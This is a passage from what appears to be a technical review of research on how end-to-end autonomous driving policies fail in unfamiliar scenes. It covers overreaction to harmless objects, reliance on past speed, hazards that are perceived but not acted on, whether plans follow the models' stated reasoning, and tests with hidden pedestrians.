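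These runs also show that the driving score, one half of the combined score in *Fail2Drive*, can be higher for a policy that hits cars than for one that stops. SimLingo averaged 52.2 on the blocked widths by driving into the cars and continuing. The policies that always stopped averaged about 40 because they covered less of the route.

The strangest scenes have a large wall across the road, usually printed with a full-size photograph of a road. All four policies' scores fell from about 100 to 0. The picture may have fooled SimLingo, which in one run steered along the road in the picture and identified a car in it. But the picture cannot explain every failure, because PlanT 2.0 receives no images, TransFuser++ has lidar that registers a solid surface, and no policy succeeded even with the one wall in five that had no road picture. As with the hay bales, the more general problem is probably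 that nothing in training had taught the policies to stop and wait.

SimLingo had similar trouble with a small group of pedestrians walking along its lane. It should have slowed and followed them, or overtaken safely. Its score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, with collisions in 87% of cases. SimLingo also generates text describing its actions, which often mentioned following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It had learned to follow vehicles but did not apply this to pedestrians.

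### Harmless objects

A policy that has linked cones with lane changes will probably also overreact to cones that don't affect its path. *Fail2Drive* tests this with scenes where the right response is to drive on normally: construction sites in the opposite lane or off the road, crowds standing on the pavement, objects that leave the lane clear, and bus stops or advertisements showing a child or a red light.

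The scores changed little (see the last row of the earlier table), and Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that avoiding overreaction is much easier for these policies than producing new behaviour. PlanT 2.0 was the exception, making a full evasive manoeuvre for a construction site beside its lane and another for a single mailbox on the centre line. The mailbox stood about where a cone would in a CARLA construction scene. PlanT 2.0 has only one class for static objects, so a mailbox and a cone differ in its input only by the dimensions of their bounding boxes.

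SimLingo reacted more mildly. It slowed and prepared to change lanes beside the construction site, then usually carried on. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 both drove about 10% slower on average in the harmless scenes than on the matching ordinary routes. Slowing down for no reason lowers the score only slightly, so the table probably understates overreaction. It can matter more on a real road, because a following driver doesn't expect it.

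The newer policy TFv6 also overreacts. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine and two waste bins at the roadside and moved them into the lane by varying amounts, always leaving plenty of room to pass. TFv6 stopped and failed to pass in 20 of 36 runs. It stopped even when nothing stuck out into the lane and passed reliably only when the objects stuck out furthest, which is the opposite of what the geometry would justify. Bulat and colleagues suggest that the policy was reacting to the clutter itself. TransFuser++ and SimLingo passed cleanly every time in the same scenes, so end-to-end policies don't seem to share this problem in general.

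### Size

Size should matter to a driver when the danger is hitting the object itself, as with a box in the lane, but not when the object is a ball that a child may follow. Testing whether a policy makes this distinction requires changing an object's size while keeping its shape, position and type the same. None of the three studies reports such a test.

The most direct claim about size comes from Gerstenecker and colleagues, who attribute PlanT 2.0's failures on blocked roads to overfitting to exact sizes and locations. They inferred this from the pattern of failures and did not vary size separately. They also observe that policies did well when the object that should cause braking was similar in scale and pose to the familiar one. The animal results are consistent with this, but a pig differs from a pedestrian in height, outline and posture, so any of these could be why a detector misses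 it. *Fail2Drive* also includes a printed picture of a child at two scales but does not report separate results for each.

Bulat and colleagues came closer by keeping the layout the same for every object. They put 14 objects at the roadside, each sticking out half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 metres of free road beside it. The objects included a traffic cone, a cardboard box, an iron plank, a plastic chair, a trampoline, a playground slide and a vending machine. Each policy drove past each object three times.

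HiP-AD, SimLingo and TransFuser++ passed all 14 objects cleanly in every run. TFv6 stopped for the vending machine and the plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed the other twelve objects every time. BridgeDrive passed the vending machine late in two runs. Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, since TFv6 stopped for a chair but drove past a trampoline. However, TFv6 stopped in only four of its 42 runs, and Bulat and colleagues say that more runs per object are needed to confirm that the object made the difference.

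The amount of room mattered far more than the object. In a separate set of scenes, the same type of vending machine stuck out by 0.49 to 0.68 metres but left as little as 2.32 metres of free road. SimLingo, which had passed the machine in all three runs with 8 metres of room, hit it in all 36 runs in these scenes. So did TFv6, BridgeDrive and the rule-based expert. TFv6 and BridgeDrive were trained on the expert's driving, so they can't be expected to avoid an obstacle that the expert hits.

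There is even less evidence on small debris and small animals. Of the 14 objects, the plank and the cardboard box are the closest to debris. The policies passed both without trouble, but they had ample room and were unlikely to hit them anyway. None of these studies reports results for anything as small as a ball.

### Colour

Cones are orange and stop signs are red so that drivers will recognise them quickly, but a ball's colour should make no difference to how a driver responds. A good policy would use colour only where it helps identify an object.

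None of *Fail2Drive*, *PlanT 2.0* and *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports a test that changes only an object's colour. The PlanT 2.0 model does show that severe dependence on particular objects can arise without colour, because it receives no colour information.

The closest experiment covered parts of stop signs with snow, stickers and other textures, without changing the signs' shape or position. Three of the four policies were unaffected. The fourth, SimLingo, went from violating stop signs in 6% of scenes to 33%, mostly at the most heavily covered signs. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation. This suggests that the policies can tolerate a fair amount of change in a sign's surface, at least when they saw that type of sign often in training. However, the textures hid parts of the sign as well as changing its colours, so the experiment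 does not isolate the effect of colour. A change of lighting can alter a policy's plan more than a pedestrian does, as the next section describes, but it affects the whole image rather than one object.

In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, ran a more controlled test of clothing on real cars. It put a pedestrian dummy in different clothes and found that reflective strips, which people wear to be seen, could stop some cars' automatic emergency braking from responding. Emergency braking is a separate function that intervenes when a collision is close, whereas an end-to-end policy plans the whole drive. Reflective material also changes brightness at night more than it changes colour. An end-to-end policy could have the same weakness if its training data contained few people in reflective clothing, but that would need its own test.

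### Does the simulator exaggerate the problem?

CARLA has a small set of objects, so policies trained there see the same cones, signs and parked cars repeatedly. This training does little to make them learn anything more general than a link between a certain arrangement of cones and a lane change. Real roads are far more varied, so a policy trained on real driving might not fail so easily. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker and colleagues blame the construction-site errors on the low diversity of obstacles. They expect their findings to apply to camera-based policies in CARLA, but acknowledge that some may not apply outside it.

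This is a good reason not to read the 22.8% as an estimate for real cars, but a weaker reason to dismiss the mechanism, because even in varied real recordings, the few examples of any one rare hazard can be as alike as CARLA's construction sites. Commercial developers do have much more data and may have searched for these cases, but we can't tell from the simulator results how much that helps.

Adding more object models might not be enough either. Many of the unfamiliar obstacles in *Fail2Drive* came from the same source as CARLA's original objects, so their graphics were not especially unfamiliar. Another class of scenes used familiar car models parked at odd angles. Performance still dropped noticeably, and HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted the usual parking angle whatever the real one was. SimLingo uses a vision-language model previously trained on varied images, but its combined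 score still fell by 23.1% overall.

Later policies score higher but have not closed the gap. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates for five newer systems alongside the original ones. Before these five, the best learned policy succeeded on 61.1% of the changed routes.

| System | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
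| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The five learned systems have an average drop of 22.0%, almost the same as that of the original seven. BridgeDrive succeeds on 95% of ordinary routes but fails on a quarter of the changed ones. Driving in unfamiliar scenes has therefore improved only roughly in proportion to driving in familiar ones.

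BLUE is SimLingo with a small added network that decides at each frame whether the model should write text before it plans. Ling and colleagues found that writing text helped SimLingo on 14.5% of the routes in a standard CARLA test and harmed it on 23.6%. Choosing when to write raised the success rate on the changed *Fail2Drive* routes from 55% to 59%.

A different kind of training helped the same model more. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, let SimLingo drive CARLA's public training routes, had an expert take over when it failed or was about to, and retrained it on the expert's corrections. Success on the changed routes rose from 55% to 66%, although the extra training used none of the benchmark's new scenarios. So a shortage of object models can't be the only cause of SimLingo's failures. Some probably came from too little practice at avoiding or recovering from dangerous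 situations, whatever the object. The retrained model's success rate on the standard test also rose by 6.2 percentage points, so part of the improvement may be better driving in general.

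## If the policy sees the hazard, does it act on it?

In one of the blocked-road scenes, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle ahead and still drove into it, so some failures must arise after perception. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, separate three possible causes of an unsafe plan:

- The network's internal representation of the scene contains no usable information about the hazard.
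- The representation contains the hazard, but the part of the network that generates motion can't produce a safe response, such as a full stop.
- The representation contains the hazard and the network can produce a safe response, but the hazard has too little influence on the plan. Cercola and colleagues call this a perception-action binding gap.

Each cause needs a different repair. For example, better perception won't help a policy that already has the information but doesn't use it. But the crash looks the same from outside the car in every case, so the researchers tested the internal workings of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5.

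### Finding the hazard inside the network

One study used pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, in one of them. The model generated six plans for each scene. The main measure was footprint intrusion, the share of plans in which the car's outline would overlap the obstacle's. It was 58.1% over 144 obstacle scenes at six sites, and 65.0% over 91 scenes at six other sites.

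The researchers then trained a linear decoder, essentially a weighted sum of the network's internal visual values, to distinguish scenes with an obstacle from those without. It reached an AUC of 0.998, meaning that for a randomly chosen pair of scenes, one of each kind, it scores the obstacle scene higher 99.8% of the time. Yet the driving model's plans ran into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away.

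Most of the plans at 8 metres braked nearly to a stop, but too late. The 58.1% includes some collisions that no amount of braking could have prevented by then. The decoder also has the fairly easy task of detecting whether an object is there at all. It doesn't show that the planner uses this information, or that the network represents everything else a driver would need to know about the object.

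These were open-loop tests, so the policy had no chance to correct itself as it came closer. To test whether it would, Cercola and colleagues let it drive in AlpaSim, in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. In 38 scenes, another car was driving ahead in the same lane, and they either let that car continue or stopped it at a point on its recorded path. The policy never touched the car when it kept moving. In 24 of the scenes, the policy had to brake to avoid the stopped car, and it hit the car in 13 of them. It had slowed by only about 2 m/s compared with the run where the other car kept going.

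A second closed-loop test placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in the lane. Of the 18 scenes that the policy had driven cleanly without the car, 13 now ended in a collision. The policy could have stopped in time by braking gently, at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², when the car was still 8 to 24 metres away.

### The car's own speed as a shortcut

To measure how much a hazard influences the plan, an experimenter changes the hazard and keeps everything else fixed. Cercola and colleagues write the influence of a hazard $h$ as

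$$\Delta_h(e) = D\big(q(z(o_{h_1}, e)),\ q(z(o_{h_0}, e))\big)$$

Here $o_{h_1}$ and $o_{h_0}$ are what the sensors record with and without the hazard, and $e$ is the ego history, which is the same in both cases. The network combines them into a representation $z$, $q$ is the distribution of plans it generates from $z$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. In practice the researchers used simpler measures, such as how far the plan travels before the car stops.

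On 120 clips of real driving in the United States, removing only the ego history shifted the planned positions along the road about ten times as far as blanking only the cameras did. The ratio was about 12 on another 120 clips, which NVIDIA labels as long-tail events such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic. The cameras had much more relative influence on steering, though.

Some of this is appropriate. A car doing 50 km/h will cover nearly 14 metres in the next second almost whatever lies ahead, and a policy without the car's current speed can't predict its position correctly even on an empty road. In many clips, the images may also show no reason to change speed. The ratio alone doesn't prove a fault. The closed-loop tests are better evidence because the stopped car in them did require a different plan.

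Other work points to the same shortcut. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) trained a different VLA and tested it in 150 AlpaSim scenes. It hit something in front of it in roughly a quarter of the runs, and in 64% of those collisions its final plan contained no deceleration. Hiratsuka et al. suspect that the policy relied on its own past motion, although hiding parts of that history during training brought no clear gain. The policy did make some use of its cameras, since replacing the images with black frames raised the error at the end of its 2.5-second plans from 1.02 to 1.56 metres.

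The shortcut can also keep a car still when it should move. *DriveMA* (2026) shows three cases in which a car is stopped at a traffic light that has turned green, but a planner called RAP still tends to plan almost no movement. Pre-trained vision-language models don't necessarily correct for this. When *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave such models a false value for the car's own speed, they generally followed it instead of checking it against the images, and their scores on two tasks fell below a random baseline.

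Relying on past speed is a form of the copycat problem described earlier. Clips that would penalise it are rare because human drivers slow down early. In nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in which a car was still moving fast towards a stationary obstacle in its path.

The same rarity makes the problem hard to detect in ordinary tests. The researchers collected 273 moments from real recordings in which the car was moving and a stationary object, usually a vehicle parked at the kerb, was 8 to 45 metres ahead. Only 2.5% of Alpamayo's plans intruded, since none of these scenes required braking. A developer who tested only on such recordings would probably conclude that the model handles stationary objects well.

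### Adding influence while the plan forms

If the network can brake but the hazard has too little influence, then increasing that influence should produce safe plans without retraining. Cercola and colleagues did this inside the action decoder. Their method, called guidance, adds a correction to each round in which the decoder refines its plan:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u(x) - \eta\, \nabla E(x)$$

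Here $x$ is the partly formed plan at the start of a round, and $x_{\text{new}}$ is the plan at the end. The term $u(x)$ is the network's normal update, which depends on its inputs and reasoning. The penalty $E$ rises as the plan goes further past a safe stopping point, which the method sets from information about the obstacle. The gradient $\nabla E$ is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the plan back towards the stopping point without changing the network's weights. The factor $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction, which starts near zero and peaks halfway through the process.

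The safe stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \max(\hat d - \hat\ell - L_{\text{ego}} - b,\ 1)$$

where $\hat d$ is the distance to the obstacle's centre, $\hat\ell$ is half the obstacle's length, $L_{\text{ego}}$ allows for the front of the car, and $b$ is a safety margin. As an example with invented values, take an obstacle 4 metres long, 4 metres for $L_{\text{ego}}$ and a 1-metre margin. If the obstacle's centre is 20 metres away, the car has 13 metres in which to stop. If it is 8 metres away, the car has only 1 metre, which is why the closest test scenes were so hard.

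In the first version of the experiment, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and size from the simulator. Intrusion fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites, and all the remaining intrusions were at 8 metres. Since the same network now produced safe stops, an inability to brake can't explain most of the original failures. In the closed-loop test with the stopped car, collisions fell from 13 of 24 to none.

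A real car can't get an obstacle's location from a simulator, so the researchers trained small readouts to estimate, from Alpamayo's own visual data, whether there was an obstacle and how far away it was. The table shows the intrusion rates.

| Source of the obstacle information | Original sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact position and size | 14.5% | 6.0% |
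| Visual data pooled over the whole image | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| Pooled data, with a telephoto camera added | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Visual data with image positions kept | 16.3% | 11.7% |

Pooling reduces the image to a few overall statistics and loses much of the information about where things are. At the original sites, the pooled readout shortened the plans by 4.63 metres even on empty roads, so part of its apparent advantage over exact geometry came from overreaction. The readout that kept image positions didn't have this problem, and it removed most of the intrusions at the new sites.

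Guidance added only 3.8 milliseconds to a planning cycle that took 2.3 seconds in this set-up. A developer could also generate several plans and pick the safest, but that fails if all of them hit the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues report that all six plans intruded in 21.5% of their real scenes. This contradicts the 2.5% given above unless the two figures come from different camera inputs.

The harder problem is deciding when to apply guidance. In the closed-loop test that ended without collisions, guidance was always on and had the exact position of the other car. The median closest distance to that car was 18 metres, so the policy was stopping far earlier than it needed to. With guidance always on in the 273 real scenes, the planned distance followed the distance to the object instead of the car's speed. Most of those objects were parked cars that the driver could pass, so the guided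 policy probably planned many needless stops.

The readouts trained in CARLA also stopped working on AlpaSim's more realistic images. After retraining on those images, they could detect vehicles again, but they were better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped car from one driving ahead. This weakens the claim that the network had all the information it needed. The network clearly represents an object's presence, but it may represent the fact that the object has stopped poorly, or in a form that a small readout can't recover. The right response to a context-dependent hazard often depends on whether the object has stopped.

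The method also needs an obstacle's position, so it could stop a car short of a ball but couldn't account for a child whom no sensor has detected.

### Erasing a pedestrian from real images

All the hazards in these experiments were artificial. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead took real images with a pedestrian near the car's path and used software to erase the pedestrian, a method they call the Check-Up. If a policy responds to pedestrians, its plan should change when the pedestrian disappears.

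The study tested six policies. Three were VLAs: SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. The other three, LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, are planners that descend from TransFuser and have no language model. To check the editing, the study used a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in all the original images but in only 8.5% of the images where the software had erased the pedestrian.

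The researchers also made a version of each image that looked like night, with the pedestrian still there. They measured the difference between two plans $X$ and $Y$ as the average distance between the car's positions at the same moments over 2.5 seconds:

$$\bar D(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \lVert X_t - Y_t \rVert$$

This gives two displacements for each policy and scene:

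$$F = \bar D(X^O, X^R) \qquad I = \bar D(X^O, X^N)$$

$X^O$ is the plan for the original image, $X^R$ the plan with the pedestrian removed, and $X^N$ the plan with night-style lighting. $F$ measures the effect of the pedestrian and $I$ the effect of the lighting. $F$ can also be large if the plan moves towards the pedestrian, so a change counted as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least half a metre on average and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Where a night-style plan existed, $F$ also had to be larger than $I$.

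In most of the 246 main scenes, recorded in Singapore, the real car was stationary, so there was little to avoid. Yang and colleagues therefore also ran the policies with the input speed set to 4 or 8 m/s. Six policies and three speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian was about to be. Seeing the pedestrian led to real avoidance in only 15 of these (1.9%). No policy's median gain in clearance exceeded 3 centimetres.

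The next table gives results from a second set of real images, from nuScenes. The benefit score runs from −1 to 1 and combines four measures of how much safer the plan is with the pedestrian visible. The human driver's path scored 0.57.

| Policy | Planned distance relative to the human | Benefit from seeing the pedestrian | Pedestrian's effect relative to lighting's | Planned speed in night-style images |
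|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | +37% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | +12% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | −8% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | +16% |

Changing the lighting moved every policy's plan at least twice as far as erasing the pedestrian did. Lighting can matter to driving, since a careful driver may go more slowly at night, but three of the policies planned to go faster. Yang and colleagues also wrote down seven predictions from the Boston images before analysing those from Singapore. Four came true, including that the lighting change would affect every policy's plan more than erasing the pedestrian would.

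A policy can avoid collisions in such a test for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive rarely reached the pedestrian because it planned to travel only half as far as the human did. SimLingo planned to go more than twice as far and collided most. When its plan did change, the plan moved towards the pedestrian more often than away.

The 1.9% is not an estimate of how often these policies would avoid a pedestrian on the road. The tests were open-loop, so a policy that would have braked a moment later got no credit. The 2.5-second horizon is also short, but this matters less for the 787 cases, because in each of them the plan reached the pedestrian within that time. The added speeds are a more serious problem because most of the images came from a stationary car, so a policy that uses several frames received images that showed no motion along with a speed of 8 m/s. However, at the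 recorded speeds alone, the plan avoided the pedestrian in only one of 53 relevant cases, also 1.9%.

Some of the policies were also tested outside their training domain. SimLingo had trained only in CARLA but was tested on real images. The three planners without a language model had trained on data similar to the main scenes, but not on nuScenes. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 had trained on related data and still showed almost no benefit from seeing the pedestrian, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation.

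### Do plans follow the stated reasoning?

Text output such as "slow down, a child may follow the ball" seems to offer a way to check whether a VLA has understood the scene, but the check only helps with safety if the VLA's plan follows the text.

Cercola and colleagues tested this by turning a stopped car 8 metres ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of Alpamayo's explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. They treat this result only as supporting evidence, because turning the car changes the images as well as the text. The plan may also have had little room to change, since most plans at that distance already involved braking nearly to a stop.

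In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison using KITScenes LongTail, their new dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded in south-west Germany, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. For each plan, their software compared the model's stated steering and acceleration with the planned motion, both in the first three seconds and in the last two.

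All four actions matched in 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model. The rate was 16% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14% for the newer Alpamayo 2, although Alpamayo 2 produced the best plans of the ten reasoning models tested. Matching all four is a demanding standard, and the average share of individual actions that matched was between 50% and 77%. The Alpamayo models may be at a particular disadvantage because they normally write a single sentence, which may not describe what the car will do four seconds later.

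When the text and the plan disagreed, the text was usually better. Wagner and colleagues converted the stated actions into motion with a simple model of a car, which improved the average planning score for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose plans were better than their stated actions. This is consistent with the test with the turned car, because a planner can be better than its explanations on average and still fail to brake in the rare case where the explanation is right.

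The reasoning text seems to have little effect on the plan. Hiding it from Alpamayo 1.5's decoder slightly raised the model's planning score, from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10. The two Alpamayo models still produced largely sensible plans when researchers made the reasoning nonsensical. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the driving models produced nearly identical plans as long as they had images or ego history.

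Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a somewhat larger effect. They rewrote each model's own reasoning to call for a different action, then subtracted the effect of rewording alone. The remaining effect on Alpamayo 1.5's plan was 14% to 19% as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and a model called ORION reacted more to removing the text than to changing its meaning.

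They also checked whether the car went to the side that the text named. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because its text often describes a small nudge within the lane. On a bend, the road's curve can easily outweigh that nudge and determine which side the plan ends on.

Training can strengthen the link between a model's written reasoning and its plan. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share a design, but only Alpamayo 1.5 went through reinforcement learning. Two of the three kinds of rewriting moved Alpamayo-R1's plans by less than 3.2% of the camera effect, compared with 14% to 19% for Alpamayo 1.5. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its written reasoning makes it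 more confident in its plan. This encourages the reasoning and plan to agree but not to be correct, so a model could earn the reward by overlooking the child in both.

Another option is to compare the text with the plan while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the text usually refers to things in the scene, as in staying behind a van, whereas the plan is only a list of coordinates. A monitor has to locate the van before it can check whether the text and plan agree.

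### From research models to commercial ones

These studies cover only driving policies with public weights, which excludes Tesla's and Waymo's. Commercial developers have far more recordings and can train a policy on its own mistakes in simulation, which directly penalises driving into a stopped car. They can also search for the exact situation that Cercola and colleagues tested. A collision rate of 13 in 24 would be obvious in a deployed fleet, so it would be wrong to apply that figure to cars on sale.

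Commercial policies could also have the speed shortcut, because any developer who starts from human recordings has data in which past speed predicts future speed very well and stationary obstacles rarely require late braking. More data and practice may fix this for stopped cars, which are common enough to collect examples of, but it is less clear that they would fix it for a ball with a child behind it. No developer appears to have published a test of a commercial policy with matched scenes like these.

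The closest thing to such a test uses openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, which is used on real roads. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted its network to follow a route and drove it through 433 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim, with and without a rule that limited speed based on the network's own estimate of the vehicle ahead. The policy was at fault for a front collision in 76 scenes without the limit and 15 with it.

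The network therefore had enough information about the vehicle ahead to prevent most of these collisions, but its planned speed didn't reflect it. This resembles the gap in Alpamayo, except that Gao and colleagues deliberately left braking to the speed limit, and their extra training in simulation included no examples of slowing down. The 76 collisions are thus partly a result of how they adapted the network, and can't show how well openpilot's original plan would have braked without the limit.

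## Can a policy anticipate a hazard from motion and hidden space?

In the tests described so far, the obstacle or pedestrian was in view. Cameras cannot detect a child hidden behind a parked van, so a policy has to slow down because of other things it can see, such as a ball rolling out between two cars, a gap wide enough to hide a person, or a school at closing time.

The benefit of slowing early comes from how stopping distance depends on speed. A car travelling at speed $v$ that begins to brake after a delay $t$, with deceleration $a$, stops in a distance of

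$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car whose software starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows the car at 8 m/s². From 30 km/h the car needs 6.8 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 20 km/h. From 20 km/h it needs 3.6 metres and stops in time. A human driver who takes a full second to react needs 7.5 metres even from 20 km/h. Fast reactions make up for some lack of anticipation, but not when the child steps out very close to the car.

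### Early reaction or inference?

A policy can slow down before a child appears either because it infers that a child may be hidden nearby or because it uses a shortcut, such as slowing for any object in the lane or on any street with parked vans. An experimenter could distinguish inference from such shortcuts by testing the policy on four versions of one street, with or without a ball, and with either a row of parked vans or an open, empty pavement. In each version, the experimenter would measure the car's speed at the point where a child would first come into view.

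A policy that reacts only to the ball should slow equally with or without the vans. One that has learned to slow beside vans should do so even when there is no ball. A policy that treats the ball as a sign of a hidden child should slow most when there is both a ball and somewhere for a child to hide. Varying the ball's direction provides another test, because a ball rolling out from behind the vans is better evidence of a child there than one rolling towards them from the open side of the street.

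Passing this test wouldn't prove that the network represents a child, since a learned association between balls, vans and braking could produce the same speeds. The difference hardly matters for safety, provided the association also holds on streets unlike those in training. None of the studies below ran this experiment, but each addresses part of the question.

### How people drive past hidden space

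*Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) cites work by McKenna and Horswill that links human drivers' skill at perceiving hazards directly to accident risk. In the paper's own experiment, 24 people from Honda's research institute drove past a parked vehicle in a simulator. The vehicle was a van or a larger truck, parked either clear of the road or about 10% on it, and the road was either one-way or had oncoming traffic. In 30% of cases, a pedestrian walked out from behind the vehicle.

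Both the size and the position of the parked vehicle had a statistically significant effect on how people drove. On the one-way road, drivers began moving away from it 36 to 40 metres before reaching it, compared with 13 to 16 metres when there was oncoming traffic. Size made almost no difference to that distance, but it affected where drivers swerved most. With oncoming traffic, they swerved most about 11 metres before a van but right beside a truck. The researchers suggest that the truck blocked the view of the road, so drivers had to creep into the other lane to get past.

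These results don't clearly show that the drivers were allowing for a hidden pedestrian. A car also needs more room around a truck that sticks out into the road to avoid hitting the truck itself. The analysis also left out runs that ended in a collision.

Human drivers don't set a very high standard in this situation. 23 of the 24 drivers hit the hidden pedestrian at least once, even though a practice run had shown them pedestrians crossing from behind vans.

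Parashar and colleagues then trained models on the collision-free runs to set limits on the car's speed and its position across the road for the next five seconds. The limits were stricter when there was oncoming traffic, as they should be. But the evaluation consisted mainly of inspecting plots, and the system relied on a separate perception module to supply the hazard's size and position. This suggests that a model can imitate human caution in one known situation, which is much easier than recognising the situation.

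### Hidden road users with controlled timing

To test a policy's response to hidden hazards, an experimenter needs to control when each one becomes visible. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to recorded traffic from Waymo's Open Motion Dataset. Recordings rarely contain such encounters. When the researchers replayed 33,648 scenes without adding a road user, only three contained a suitable conflict.

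OnCue works backwards from a collision. A simple reference car follows the recorded route and responds to the recorded traffic, but not to the added road user. The software chooses where and when the two should touch, then finds where the road user must be when it first becomes visible. The time between the two events is the reaction window:

$$W = t_c - t_e$$

Here $t_e$ is when the road user first becomes visible, and $t_c$ is when it makes contact with the reference car. The software then finds a hidden starting position, and a trained network fills in realistic movement between the fixed points. In 90% to 97% of the encounters that passed the software's checks, depending on the type of road user, both events occurred within 0.2 seconds of the requested times.

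A separate program then tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking and steering to find out whether the reference car could have avoided the collision:

- In a Reactive test, at least one manoeuvre works if the car begins it when the road user becomes visible.
- In an Anticipatory test, the program finds no such manoeuvre, but it does find one that works if the car begins earlier, at the moment the road user would have been visible through the vehicles hiding it.

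A real car can't see through a van, so to pass an Anticipatory test, a planner normally has to slow down or move over before anyone comes into view.

Ma and colleagues compared several planners. Three use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for adjusting speed to traffic. PDM-Closed generates possible paths and scores them with rules. LatentDriver is a learned planner that, like PlanT 2.0, receives a list of road users instead of camera images. The table gives the results for pedestrians, and its last column gives the median distance covered in four seconds when the Anticipatory tests were run with the pedestrian removed.

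| Planner | Collisions, Reactive | Collisions, Anticipatory | Anticipatory, with see-through obstacles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, visible traffic only | 6.5% | 100% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| IDM, with imagined hidden road users | 0.4% | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| IDM, always slow | 0.2% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
| PDM-Closed | 26.0% | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 69.7% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

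The 100% is almost guaranteed, because the first planner drives much like the reference car, and these are the tests in which the reference car couldn't avoid a collision by reacting. The other two IDM planners show that caution works even when the planner can't see the pedestrian, but they drove much more slowly. Driving slowly everywhere led to fewer collisions than planning for possible hidden pedestrians, and the car also travelled further. In the hidden-vehicle tests, the planner that allowed for possible hidden vehicles collided with them slightly more often than the slow one (16.0% against 11.1%) but covered 49 metres instead of 37.

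Poor anticipation alone doesn't explain LatentDriver's collisions. It hit pedestrians nearly as often when it had time to react as when it didn't, and making the obstacles see-through didn't help. Ma and colleagues think the likely reason is that LatentDriver receives information only about road users within an 80-by-20-metre area around the car, which excludes some visible pedestrians.

Apparent successes can mislead too. The researchers varied the reaction window from one to three seconds in the same situations. With the longer window, PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, as expected, but LatentDriver's rose from 66% to 82%. In 29 situations, LatentDriver avoided the cyclist with one second of warning but hit the cyclist with three. It had typically been about a second ahead of the reference car, so in the one-second runs it probably got past before the cyclist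 arrived. A test with only the one-second window would have counted those runs as safe driving.

Collisions caused by a policy's poor reaction can also easily be misattributed to hidden space. A common way to identify collisions caused by hidden space is to keep those that disappear when the obstacles are made see-through. Ma and colleagues applied this method to PDM-Closed and kept 56 cases, but in 35 of them the reference car could still have avoided the collision after the road user came into view.

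Many of these cases depend on how fast the car approaches. When the researchers slowed the reference car by 20% and regenerated the tests, about half of the Anticipatory tests for pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive. In those tests, a good reaction could now prevent a collision that had been unavoidable by reaction alone at the original speed.

### Training on hidden hazards

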